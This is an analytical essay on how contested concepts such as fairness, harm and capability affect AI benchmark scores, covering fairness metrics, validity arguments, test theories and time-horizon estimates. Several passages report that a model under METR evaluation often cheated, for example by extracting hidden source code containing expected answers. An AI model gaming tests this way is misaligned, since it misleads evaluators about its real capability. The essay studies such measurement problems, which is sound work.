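|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The program's makers can say it is fair because, in both groups, four out of five people labeled high-risk will reoffend. A defendant in group A who would never reoffend can reply that he was four times as likely to get that label as a similar person in group B.

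The makers could lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05, but only by giving up something else. If they kept the FNR at 0.2, the PPV in group A would rise to about 0.94, so a high-risk label would be stronger evidence against someone in A than against someone in B. If they kept the PPV at 0.8, the FNR in group A would have to be 0.8, and the program would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or every high-risk label is correct. (It also disappears if the program never catches a reoffender, but nobody would want that program.)

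No definition could combine all three requirements, and more data would help only if it eliminated every wrong label. But this arithmetic identity does not prove that fairness is a contested concept. Someone who is sure that fairness means equal predictive value can accept every figure in the table and call the unequal false positive rates unfortunate but not unfair. To show that this person has overlooked something, the defendant in group A needs a moral argument about what courts owe innocent people.

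### Keeping the incompatible metrics

Dai and Xiao think researchers facing such conflicts should keep several metrics, even if no system can satisfy them all. Many researchers instead try to choose the one right metric. Each metric expresses a moral position that some people hold, so dropping one leaves those people unrepresented. Psychologists have found, for instance, that people in individualist cultures tend to favour rewards in proportion to contribution, while people in collectivist cultures put more weight on equality and need. Like Cartwright and Runhardt, Dai and Xiao think a single number loses part of a concept's meaning, in their case because a concept such as fairness has no one feature common to all its uses.

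They also argue on practical grounds that a system trained to do well on conflicting metrics has less opportunity to exploit the weaknesses of any one of them. Their evidence mostly comes from combining different goals, such as diagnosing disease from medical images while protecting patients' privacy, so it does little to show whether training on rival definitions of fairness has the same benefit.

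For regulators who may want one clear standard, Dai and Xiao suggest setting a tolerance for each metric instead of demanding perfect equality. They cite a study of 18 real datasets that found many models that nearly satisfied incompatible definitions of fairness at once. In the court example, suppose a regulator allows gaps of up to 10 percentage points. The makers might be able to raise the threshold for a high-risk label in group A and lower it in group B, so that A had a PPV of 0.85 and an FNR of 0.25, and B had a PPV of 0.75 and an FNR of 0.15. The identity then gives false positive rates of about 13% for A and 7% for B, so every gap is within the limit.

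This is an improvement on 20% and 5%, but the rate in group A is still almost twice as high as in the other group. The program also treats two people with the same predicted risk differently if they belong to different groups, which many people would call unfair. The 10-point tolerance is a value judgment too. Dai and Xiao acknowledge that the acceptable gap depends on the setting and on what the people affected care about, and they want every metric to come with a statement of whose values it reflects and whose it leaves out.

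They also concede that a variety of metrics represents different people's values and that inconsistency has no benefit in itself, but they expect that a set varied enough to do this will almost always contain conflicts. A court that uses the program still has to choose a threshold, and a list of metrics does not determine which one. Pluralism does at least prevent the program's makers from publishing only the metric on which it looks fair.

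### Recognizing a value without endorsing it

Alexandrova finds the most explicit case against mixed claims in Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel distinguished two kinds of value judgment. In her terms, people appraise something when they endorse an ideal and judge whether the thing meets it, and they estimate when they judge only how far the thing has the features the ideal describes. His example was anaemia. A vet can establish that a dog is anaemic by counting red blood cells, whether or not she thinks anaemia is bad for it. By the same reasoning, an annotator who thinks insults do no harm could still count the replies that break a company's rule against insults as accurately as anyone else.

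An annotator can score a test without sharing the values behind it, but the scoring rule still reflects a value judgment by whoever wrote it. A blood count can settle whether an animal is anaemic because vets broadly agree on what anaemia is. Psychologists can measure mood, life satisfaction and good functioning without endorsing any of them, but they cannot report one of the three as "well-being" without taking a position on what it is to live well. Alexandrova thinks that scientists should keep making mixed claims, which are empirical claims whose terms presuppose value judgments. She asks them to state the value judgments in their measures, check whether those judgments hold up across people's disagreements, and consult the people concerned.

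A researcher who does not want to take a position can write that the program is fair if fairness requires equal predictive value, and unfair if it requires equal false positive rates. Both sides can accept that sentence. More generally, she can say that if "harm" means $H$, the rate of harmful replies is $r$, and this can be true even if $H$ is a poor account of harm. This works only if people can recognize $H$ without arguing about values again, as with the patterns in Wallach and colleagues' definition of demeaning text.

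Reporting a result as conditional on a definition ("if fairness means this, then the system is fair") is a good answer to the claim that values make measurement impossible. Values enter when someone drops the "if", which someone usually has to do eventually. A judge, for example, cannot release a defendant on condition that fairness means equal predictive value. It may still be better for the judge to choose the definition openly than for a programmer to have chosen it for her.

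People also drop the "if" from a conditional result without deciding whether the condition holds. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how this happened with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that uses an automatic classifier called Perspective to score how hateful or toxic a model's replies are. The scores show how toxic the replies are only if toxicity is what Perspective detects. According to Branford and Kraft, researchers have come to accept those scores as the standard for toxicity, despite the classifier's known biases and other limitations.

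### Contested concepts that carry no value

Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would be complex, open, and compatible with different rankings of its parts. If he was right, we could infer from the way people argue about a concept that it is evaluative. Väyrynen's *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* argues that this inference fails, using "painful" as the main counterexample. How painful a day is depends at least on the pain's intensity and duration. Suppose Monday brings ten hours of pain at level 3 out of 10, and Tuesday brings one hour at level 9. Monday was more painful if we multiply intensity by duration (30 to 9), but Tuesday was more painful if we go by the worst moment. People can reasonably disagree about which method to use, and new circumstances may give them reasons to change it.

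Nearly everyone thinks that pain is bad, but Väyrynen argues that badness is not part of the meaning of "painful". Someone who denied that pain is bad might be mistaken without misunderstanding the word. His other examples, species and money, are less likely to provoke the objection that the word itself is evaluative. Biologists count coyotes and wolves as separate species although they can interbreed, and their several criteria for species can conflict. Economists define money as a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value, and something can serve one of these functions well and another badly.

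Väyrynen also doubts that such disputes have to be endless. When one cook calls a curry spicy and another says it isn't, they may be negotiating how hot a curry has to be to count as spicy in this contest, and they can agree on an answer. People sometimes settle disputes about justice in the same way, at least for the decision in front of them. If two policies rank in the same order on equality of income and on equality of opportunity, people choosing between them have little reason to keep arguing about which kind of equality matters more.

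Two researchers may disagree about how much planning should count towards "reasoning" without disagreeing about values. Defenders of the value-based view therefore need other evidence, such as a record of why a benchmark's makers weighted its parts as they did.

Alexandrova's account survives this criticism better than Gallie's does. Suppose a hospital is short of painkillers and has to decide which of two ailments is more painful, one with short, intense attacks or a milder, chronic one. The staff might give more weight to duration because chronic pain does more damage to patients' lives. Väyrynen allows that a value can help set the standard in this way without becoming part of the meaning of "painful". But a mixed claim needs only a variable whose definition presupposes a value judgment, and the hospital's measure of pain is now such a variable. A ward that gave more weight to intensity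 only because nurses can record it more reliably could use the same word without presupposing that judgment.

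## How to tell whether a score depends on a disputed concept

Outsiders can often find out whether a benchmark's definition or weighting of a concept affects its conclusion, though they often cannot find out why its makers chose it. An evaluator rescores the same responses under each definition that competent critics hold and checks whether the conclusion changes. The conclusion may stay the same, the difference between systems may grow or shrink, or the ranking may reverse.

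### The same replies under different definitions

Imagine two chatbots, A and B, that each answer the same 100 prompts. A gives 12 offensive replies and 2 that would help someone cause an injury. B gives 4 offensive replies and 6 that would help someone cause an injury. No reply falls into both categories.

| What counts as harm | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | 12 | 4 |
| Help towards injury | 2 | 6 |
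| Either | 14 | 10 |

Both systems gave some harmful replies in every row, but which system is worse depends on what harm means. If it means offence, A gave three times as many harmful replies as B. If it means either offence or help towards injury, A gave only 1.4 times as many. If it means only help towards injury, B gave more.

Most people would probably call both kinds harmful but think one is worse. Let a reply that helps towards injury count as much as $w$ offensive replies. The totals are then

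$$H_A = 12 + 2w \qquad H_B = 4 + 6w$$

The two totals are equal when $8 = 4w$, so the ranking reverses at $w = 2$. Someone who thinks that helping to cause an injury is five times as bad as giving offence gets 22 for A and 34 for B, and prefers A. Counting each bad reply once is not neutral, because it sets $w$ at 1 and favours B.

Knowing where the ranking flips can show people that they don't need to settle a disagreement about the weight. If one person sets $w$ at 0.5 and another at 1.5, they disagree about harm but both prefer B. The weight doesn't affect the ranking of two systems if one does better on both counts. A third chatbot with 3 offensive replies and 1 that helped towards injury would beat A and B whatever the weight.

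The flip point is only as precise as the counts. If B had given 5 replies that helped towards injury instead of 6, the ranking would flip at about 2.7. A difference of one reply in 100 could easily be due to chance.

Replies graded by severity still need weights. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on training models to give safe answers instead of refusing outright, used a model to grade the harmfulness of replies on four levels, from negligible to high, based on the potential harm's severity and likelihood. These levels rank replies, but they don't establish how many "low" replies are as bad as one "high" reply.

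### What can mislead the evaluator

A score can change even when the definition stays the same, so the evaluator needs to know how much it varies for other reasons. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected replies from six models to 400 harmful requests. One language model then judged the same replies under 12 differently written prompts, all defining harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. It was the least safe model under all 12 prompts, but models in the middle of the ranking changed places. Under one prompt, 7.9% of GLM-5's replies and 5.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's were judged harmful, while under another the shares were 15.0% and 16.8%.

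If those two rankings had come from prompts using two different definitions of harm, an evaluator might have attributed the difference to the definitions, even though the prompts' wording could also explain it. To test this, she can write several prompts for each definition and check whether scores differ more between definitions than between wordings of the same definition.

Stable scores can also mislead. In Zhang's experiment, the judge found no harmful replies to requests for harassment, whichever prompt it used. But an insulting message may contain no actionable information, so a definition that included offence could have given a different result.

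A reversal in ranking under a rival definition of harm is interesting only if people hold that definition and have reasons for it. Almost any ranking will reverse under some definition, such as one that counts every reply over 50 words as harmful.

Rescoring is also limited to the replies the evaluator has. If the test contained no urgent medical questions, she cannot find out how often the systems refuse to answer them, even if her new definition counts those refusals as harm. Some definitions also depend on more than the reply, so a critic who thinks reasoning requires the right internal process cannot rescore "14 sodas" from the text alone. An unchanged ranking therefore shows only that the ranking does not depend on the choice among the definitions the evaluator tried.

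### Writing out every step from score to decision

An evaluator can look for disputed assumptions before collecting any replies. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed a method for validating educational and psychological tests. Test makers had plenty of advice on how to collect each kind of evidence for validity but little on which kinds they needed, so they could choose whichever was easiest to collect. Kane warned that they could make rapid progress without knowing whether they were going in the right direction.

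His solution was to start with what people want to conclude from the scores. The test maker writes an "interpretive argument" listing every inference from the scores to the final statement or decision, and the assumptions behind each inference. A second argument, the "validity argument", gives the evidence that the first is sound. The most useful evidence concerns the assumptions that look most doubtful at the start.

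*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's method, lists four inferences. Suppose a company counts both kinds of harmful reply equally, finds 14 from A and 10 from B, and decides to use B. Its argument would look like this:

| Inference | In the example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | From B's replies to "10 harmful replies" | A definition of harm, applied correctly |
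| Generalization | From these 100 prompts to others of the same kind | Enough prompts, fairly chosen |
| Extrapolation | From test prompts to customers' conversations | Test prompts that resemble customers' questions in the ways that matter |
| Implications | From "fewer harmful replies" to "use B" | A judgement about which harms matter most, and what else the company would gain or lose |

The dispute about harm affects the first and last inferences most directly. It also affects extrapolation, because a company worried about injury needs test prompts that resemble customers' questions about medicines, while one worried about offence might care more about how angry customers behave. Generalization is mostly statistical, and people with different ideas of harm can check it together.

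Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this method to machine learning benchmarks. They treat the step from several benchmarks to a broad task, such as image classification, as a separate inference that mainly needs theoretical arguments about what the task is. After weighing the evidence, researchers narrow the conclusion to what it supports. The company might have to replace "B is less harmful" with "B gives fewer offensive replies". *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) works through Kane's inferences for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and adds checklist questions for test makers.

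Kane also warned that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not compensate for weakness elsewhere. Reynolds adds that two well-supported steps may not connect, particularly when different people did the studies and both used the same word. One study might show that B gives fewer harmful replies than A, where "harmful" means offensive. Another might show that chatbots with fewer harmful replies cause fewer injuries, where "harmful" means helping to cause injury. Both studies could be right, but combining them to conclude that B causes fewer injuries would be a mistake, because B gives three times as many replies that help to cause injury as A does.

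Writing down the definition used at each step exposes this mistake. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) warns that practical decisions about a test can also make the harm people measure differ from the harm they defined. It recommends asking where the designers' concept of harm comes from and what it leaves out.

Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network, which supports Freiesleben's objection that Kane's method gives too little account of what such constructs are. This limitation is serious for someone who wants to build a test of reasoning, but less so for someone who only wants to know where a test depends on a particular idea of reasoning.

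In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that researchers use "validity" for two incompatible concerns: whether evidence supports what a score is supposed to mean, and whether it supports a particular use of the score. This distinction helps because someone can agree that B gave 10 harmful replies and still think the company should not use B. The score itself also involves a value judgement, though, since the company counted an insult and a dangerous instruction equally.

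The main practical weakness of Kane's method is that people tend not to write down assumptions they have never questioned. A team that has always thought of harm as offence might write "the judge labels replies correctly" without stating that definition. Kane expects critics to look for hidden assumptions, and rescoring the replies under a rival definition is a good way to show that such an assumption matters.

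### Asking whether a system without the capability could pass

Theodore Kalaitzidis starts from the capability instead of the score. His procedure in *The Evaluation Trap*, which he calls Epistematics, has four steps:

1. State the capability that people claim a system has, as they describe it in technical work and in public.
2. Identify the theoretical assumptions behind that description.
3. Work out what those assumptions require of the system's design and its environment.
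4. Check whether the proposed test can tell a system with the capability from one that gets the same results in a simpler way.

The test fails if a system without the required mechanism could pass it, or if the test cannot single out a system that has the mechanism.

His main example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for AI that learns autonomously, without people managing its training. They refer to several traditions in the study of learning, including cybernetics. In cybernetics, a learner needs a working feedback loop in which it acts on its environment, observes the effect and corrects its errors. The proposal would test a system by how many attempts it needs, compared with a person, to learn a new task, and by how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language as well as a child does.

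Kalaitzidis objects that a system could do well on both measures without learning from feedback in this way. For example, it might have learned so much from similar tasks beforehand that it needed only a few attempts. He proposes interrupting the feedback during the test. If the system still learned just as quickly, it was not learning from feedback.

The procedure exposes a disputed assumption in the benchmark, but it also adds one. As Kalaitzidis acknowledges, it assumes that mechanisms define capabilities. Someone with a behavioural view would reject this and count any system that can quickly learn almost any new task in almost any surroundings as an autonomous learner, however it does so. If such a system passed a sufficiently varied test but had no feedback loop, Kalaitzidis would call the result a false positive, while someone with the behavioural view would say that autonomous learning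 does not require a feedback loop.

Even people who agree that mechanisms matter may disagree about which one to look for. The traditions that Dupoux and colleagues cite are partly incompatible. Some treat competence as an achievement of a person in a particular setting, which makes it doubtful that any system could carry it from one setting to another. Kalaitzidis expects researchers who apply his procedure to reach similar requirements, and he regards any disagreement as a finding because they can trace it to different readings of the theory. This is reasonable if the aim is to discover what a test presupposes. But he gives only one full example, which he worked through himself, so there is little evidence yet that other researchers would reach similar requirements.

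The procedure concerns mechanisms, but Kalaitzidis proposes a largely behavioural test of it. He would reject it if ordinary benchmarks predicted what systems do in genuinely new conditions at least as well as his criteria did. Someone with a behavioural view can accept that test. If the presence of feedback loops predicted which systems cope with unfamiliar tasks, she would have a good reason to check for them, while still denying that a feedback loop is part of what "learning" means.

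She can also ask at the fourth step whether a system could pass this test but fail other tasks that the claimed capability should cover. Researchers could answer this for GSM8K by testing models on problems with unfamiliar structures, without first agreeing on what happens inside a model that reasons.

### How the damage depends on the use

A disputed definition may make a score unreliable for one use but not for another. A company choosing between two systems needs the right ranking but not the right totals. If a broader definition of harm added exactly five replies to every system's total of harmful replies, the ranking would stay the same. This is partly why ImageNet could show which programs classified images better even though their error rates changed on new data.

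Tracking a system over time requires using the same definition throughout. If a company counted only offensive replies last year and both kinds this year, A's count of harmful replies would rise from 12 to 14 even though A had not changed. The company can keep last year's replies and rescore them whenever it revises its definition.

Even with a fixed definition, a system can improve in one way and get worse in another. Suppose a new version of A gives 4 offensive replies and 4 that help towards injury. The new version's total is $4 + 4w$ and the old version's is $12 + 2w$, so the new version is an improvement only if $w$ is below 4.

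Something similar may have happened in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), which measured how further training changes a model's safety. After one Llama model was trained on GSM8K, its rate of harmful replies was well below the original model's on the SORRY-Bench benchmark, but above it on part of another benchmark, BeaverTails-Intent. The two benchmarks use different prompts and possibly different definitions of harm. Researchers would have to score one set of replies under both definitions to find out how much the definition contributed.

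A threshold is often more sensitive to the definition of harm than a ranking is, because it depends on the total. Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if at most 5 of its 100 replies are harmful. If harm means offence, the company can release B but not A. If harm means help towards injury, it can release A but not B, and if both kinds count, it can release neither. When the definition widens from offence to both kinds, A is still the worse chatbot, but the company can no longer release B.

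There is a real example in which the rule for success was in question. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

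| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

People could disagree about whether finding a hidden answer shows considerable skill with software or shows nothing about the skill the task was meant to test. If a safety rule applied to models with a time horizon above 8 hours, they wouldn't need to settle this, since all three estimates are above 8. With a limit of 40 hours, the treatment of cheating would decide whether the rule applied. The estimates were also statistically very uncertain. With cheating counted as failure, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

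METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that links levels of capability to safeguards. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the conclusion did not depend on how to count cheating, although it did depend on scores that OpenAI had supplied.

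OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but that none reached that level in AI self-improvement. OpenAI adapted its safeguards to this profile. If a disputed definition moved a model into or out of the "High" level, its safeguards could change, even if everyone agreed on how the models ranked.

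### Whether benchmarks change what words mean

All these checks assume that people have some idea of harm or reasoning that doesn't depend on the benchmark. Kalaitzidis worries that they may lose it. Researchers treat a high score as evidence of a capability, developers build systems that score well, and people gradually come to understand the capability as whatever those systems do. He calls this the circularity problem and compares it to the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which a classification helps create the things it describes.

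Circularity differs from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people use it as a target. Suppose developers train chatbots to do well on a harmlessness test that rewards refusals. Under Goodhart's law, the chatbots refuse more and their scores rise, but people can see that a chatbot that refuses to explain how to treat a burn is not harmless. The score no longer tracks harmlessness, but the meaning of "harmless" has stayed the same. In a case of circularity, people would start calling chatbots that refuse "harmless" and would think the score was accurate.

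Researchers could distinguish a change in people's idea of harm from the effect of Goodhart's law by having panels judge the same replies at different times. In the year a benchmark appears, a panel might judge 100 stored replies without seeing the benchmark's labels, and agree with 70 of those labels. If a similar panel judged the same replies ten years later and agreed with 90, its idea of harm would be closer to the benchmark's. If Goodhart's law were the only cause, the second panel should still agree with about 70 of the old labels. It should agree with a smaller share of the labels on replies from newer models, because developers had trained those models to do well on the test.

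A new law or a well-known accident, rather than the benchmark, might have changed what people regard as harmful. Researchers could compare people who had used the benchmark for years with people in a similar field who had not. If both groups' judgements had changed by the same amount, the benchmark would be an unlikely explanation.

A shift in a concept's meaning would not necessarily be bad. Thermometers changed what people meant by "temperature", but they had other reasons to accept the change, such as the close agreement between different air thermometers. Circularity is a problem if a benchmark's popularity is the only reason to accept the new meaning.

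Kalaitzidis argues for his claim but does not test it in this way. His example shows that one proposal's tests do not match the theories it cites, but not that a concept's meaning changed over time. The history of GSM8K also suggests that a benchmark does not always change what a concept means, since researchers kept arguing about whether models reason long after the best systems had reached 95%. Researchers have accepted Perspective's scores as the standard for toxicity, which looks more like circularity. But they may use the scores for convenience without believing that they capture what "toxicity" means, and their published scores look the same either way.

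## Whether a plain success rate already assumes a theory of capability

An evaluator could avoid disputed words like "toxicity" and "reasoning" by reporting only that a system solved 70 of 100 tasks. But few readers care only about those 100 tasks, so they take the result to mean that the system can solve about 70% of similar tasks. It is hard to say what "can" means in that claim.

### What a model would do if it tried

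A swimmer standing on dry land can still swim. On one old philosophical account of ability, this is because she would succeed if she tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this account to AI. On their analysis, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".

They imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. In poor light he may get many wrong without having lost his ability. He could also get them all right without having the ability, because he remembers the labels from seeing these vases before, or because he is sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the most worn. A success rate can therefore understate or overstate what Kevin can do. The same happens with language models. Researchers found in 2019 that the model BERT did well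 on tests of logical inference largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

Harding and Sharadin say a model is "trying" to add two numbers when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at adding them. This does not assume that the model wants anything. As a behavioural test, they suggest that the output should change when the numbers change and stay the same when the question is only reworded. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57, but it would also answer 57 if he asked for 24 + 34, so it was not trying to add.

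An evaluator who adopts this analysis excludes every response that was not an attempt and calculates the success rate on the rest. Suppose the system with 70 correct answers out of 100 refused 20 tasks and made genuine mistakes on 10. Excluding the refusals raises its success rate from 70% to 87.5% (70 out of 80). If 15 of the correct answers were memorized, they must also be excluded, which lowers the rate to about 85% (55 out of 65).

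Harding and Sharadin discuss several limits of the test for trying. Some tasks, such as translation, have no harmless rewordings, because any change to the text may change the right answer. A purely behavioural test also cannot separate two capabilities that always lead to the same behaviour, and they think "genuine" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to word patterns may be such a pair. They allow that researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

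Harding and Sharadin's analysis also has trouble with a model that never tries. Safety training usually makes a chatbot less likely to attempt hate speech without removing the capability, since a clever prompt can still bring it out. If the training worked so well that no prompt could elicit hate speech, many people would say that the chatbot could no longer produce it. Yet it might still be true that the chatbot would succeed if it tried. Philosophers have known similar counterexamples for decades, and Harding and Sharadin propose amending their analysis to account for which actions are practically available to the model.

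### True scores and errors

Jo and Wilson (2026) reach a similar conclusion from statistics in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*. They argue that nobody can treat a score as evidence of capability without a theory of how capability produces scores, and that most AI evaluators use a very simple theory without saying so.

Psychologists call it classical test theory. It says that

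$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon$$

where $\phi$ is the observed score, $\theta$ is the true score and $\epsilon$ is random error. The error averages zero and has nothing to do with the true score. A student with a true score of 70 might get 74 one day and 67 another, but her average over many equivalent tests would approach 70. On a benchmark, each question has its own true score, and the model's capability is the average of these, so every question counts equally.

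Jo and Wilson think this is reasonable for people but often wrong for AI systems, whose errors are less random. A small change of wording, a different setting or an earlier message in the conversation can push performance in one direction. For wording alone, they replace the equation with

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i$$

where $i$ is the question, $x_i$ is the way someone phrased it, and $s(x_i)$ is the amount by which that phrasing raises or lowers the score. Suppose a model would answer a question correctly 70% of the time on average across all natural phrasings, but 85% of the time with the phrasing in the benchmark. Asking it a thousand times in those words would give a very precise estimate of 85%, and no hint of the 70%.

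One study tested seven open models on eight tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and deciding which of two words comes first alphabetically. It sampled 20 variants of each question's wording. Average scores on the original wording differed from those on the variants by up to 15 percentage points. On a task about causation, a smaller Qwen model scored higher than a larger one on the original wording but lower on the variants.

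However, an evaluator who writes "the model got 85% on these questions, worded like this" has not assumed that errors average zero, and an operationalist could stop there. The evaluator needs a theory only when she predicts how the model would do with other wordings, and then she has to decide which wordings count as natural. I think Jo and Wilson are right that most readers of a leaderboard already draw conclusions about other wordings.

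### The same number right, but different abilities

Item response theory, which many adaptive exams use, doesn't treat every question as equally informative. In its most common form, the probability that a test-taker answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P(\phi_i = 1 \mid \theta) = \sigma(a_i\theta - b_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\phi_i = 1$ means a correct answer, and $\theta$ now stands for ability, on a scale where 0 is usually average. The question's difficulty is $b_i$, and its discrimination, $a_i$, measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

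Suppose a test has two questions, both with a difficulty of 0. Question 1 has a discrimination of 0.5 and question 2 has a discrimination of 2.

| | Chance of success at ability −1 | Chance of success at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 38% | 62% |
| Question 2 | 12% | 88% |

A correct answer to question 2 is much better evidence of high ability. Now suppose model A gets only question 1 right, and model B gets only question 2 right. Both have an accuracy of 50%. To estimate their abilities, we look for the value of $\theta$ that makes each model's answers most probable. With both difficulties at 0, that is the value for which

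$$\sum_i a_i \phi_i = \sum_i a_i\, \sigma(a_i \theta)$$

The left side is 2 for B, which gives $\theta \approx 0.86$, and 0.5 for A, which gives $\theta \approx -0.86$. Each estimate rests on only two answers, so neither is reliable. If we also assume, as Jo and Wilson do, that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the estimates shrink to 0.37 for B and −0.37 for A.

If both questions discriminated equally well, A and B would tie again, even if one question were much harder. Ranking models by accuracy therefore agrees with item response theory when all the questions discriminate equally well. When they don't, the two rankings can differ, and someone has to choose between them.

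Giving more weight to more informative questions can favor whatever most of the test measures, because evaluators usually estimate discrimination from the answers themselves. A question discriminates well if models that do well on the other questions tend to get it right. If a test contained 50 questions about algebra and one about first aid, results on the first-aid question might not correlate with results on the others, and it would get almost no weight. That makes sense for measuring what the algebra questions have in common, but not for finding out whether the model could also treat a burn.

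In Jo and Wilson's study, the two theories mostly ranked the models in the same order. Item response theory separated some models more clearly and with fewer questions. It also gave one Qwen model different ability scores on two tasks where its accuracy was the same, because one task had harder questions.

### Which skill failed

The theories' results differed more when Jo and Wilson estimated separate skills. A cognitive diagnostic model, also from educational testing, assumes that each question requires certain skills. For example, the problem 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. Suppose a test-taker with the required skills has a 10% chance of slipping, and one without them has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. If the problem requires both skills, someone who can add but not subtract gets it right 20% of the time. If either skill were enough, as with some problems that can be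 solved in two ways, the same person would get it right 90% of the time. The evaluator has to choose one of these rules before inferring skills from the answers.

Jo and Wilson assumed that models needed one of the skills in the study, "social reasoning", both to spot sarcasm and to recommend a film similar to four others. The models did comparatively well on sarcasm and badly on films. In the cognitive diagnostic model, only weak social reasoning could account for the bad film recommendations. A second statistical model let skills depend on one another and added "world knowledge", which also affected the film task. In that model, missing knowledge accounted for much of the poor performance on films, and the estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

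This study is a demonstration and provides little evidence about the best current systems. Its seven models were from the Llama-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. A separate trial with GPT-4.1 tested only the effect of rewording. Rankings of stronger models might depend more, or less, on the choice between the two test theories. The result about social reasoning depends less on the models tested, since any system with that pattern of scores would raise the same question.

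### How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can do

METR's time horizon relies on much the same mathematics as an ability estimate of 0.86, although it looks easier to interpret because its unit is hours of human work. In effect, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which difficulty equals ability, because their difference is then zero and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$.

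Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Getting from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the horizon does not necessarily mean steady growth in ability. Statisticians can test the assumption against data, as Fithian did, without settling what ability is.

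METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how cheating is counted. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, and it normally counts cheating as failure. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks slightly below that model under one rule and far above it under the other.

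Each way of scoring rule-breaking attempts fits a different idea of capability. A model that breaks the rules has failed if the capability is doing the task within them, but it has succeeded if the capability is getting the required result by any means. Harding and Sharadin's analysis supports leaving these attempts out of the success rate. If a model copies the expected answer from hidden source code, changing the stored answer but not the task would change the model's output, which suggests that it was trying to pass the test rather than do the task.

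Leaving out the cheating attempts creates a problem that Harding and Sharadin warn about, which is trusting a success rate when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Without those attempts, METR's estimate is 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The suite contains only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, so the estimate of more than 270 hours extends far beyond the tasks METR had.

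METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat. Evaluators could therefore try to write instructions that reduce cheating, and so collect more genuine attempts. They could also report two separately named results, one for doing the task as set and one for getting past the checker. A company hiring a programmer would mostly want the first, and someone worried about hacking would want both. Few people would still have a dispute once they had both numbers, although the numbers might be very uncertain.

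Success is harder to define on newer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes a task in which models design new AI evaluations and METR researchers score them. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, which gives a success rate of 0%, but other experts might have found some of them useful.

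### Intelligence as learning with few moves

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, and that performance on any particular task is a poor measure of it. By this definition, a program that beats every human at Go after an enormous amount of practice may have great skill but little intelligence. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to measure intelligence as he defines it.

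The latest of these, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of simple games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who were also new to the game. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and an AI system takes $a$ actions, where $a$ is larger than $h$, it gets a share of the credit equal to

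$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that completed every level using twice as many actions as the baseline would have a success rate of 100% and a score of 25%. Later levels also carry more weight, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays these games.

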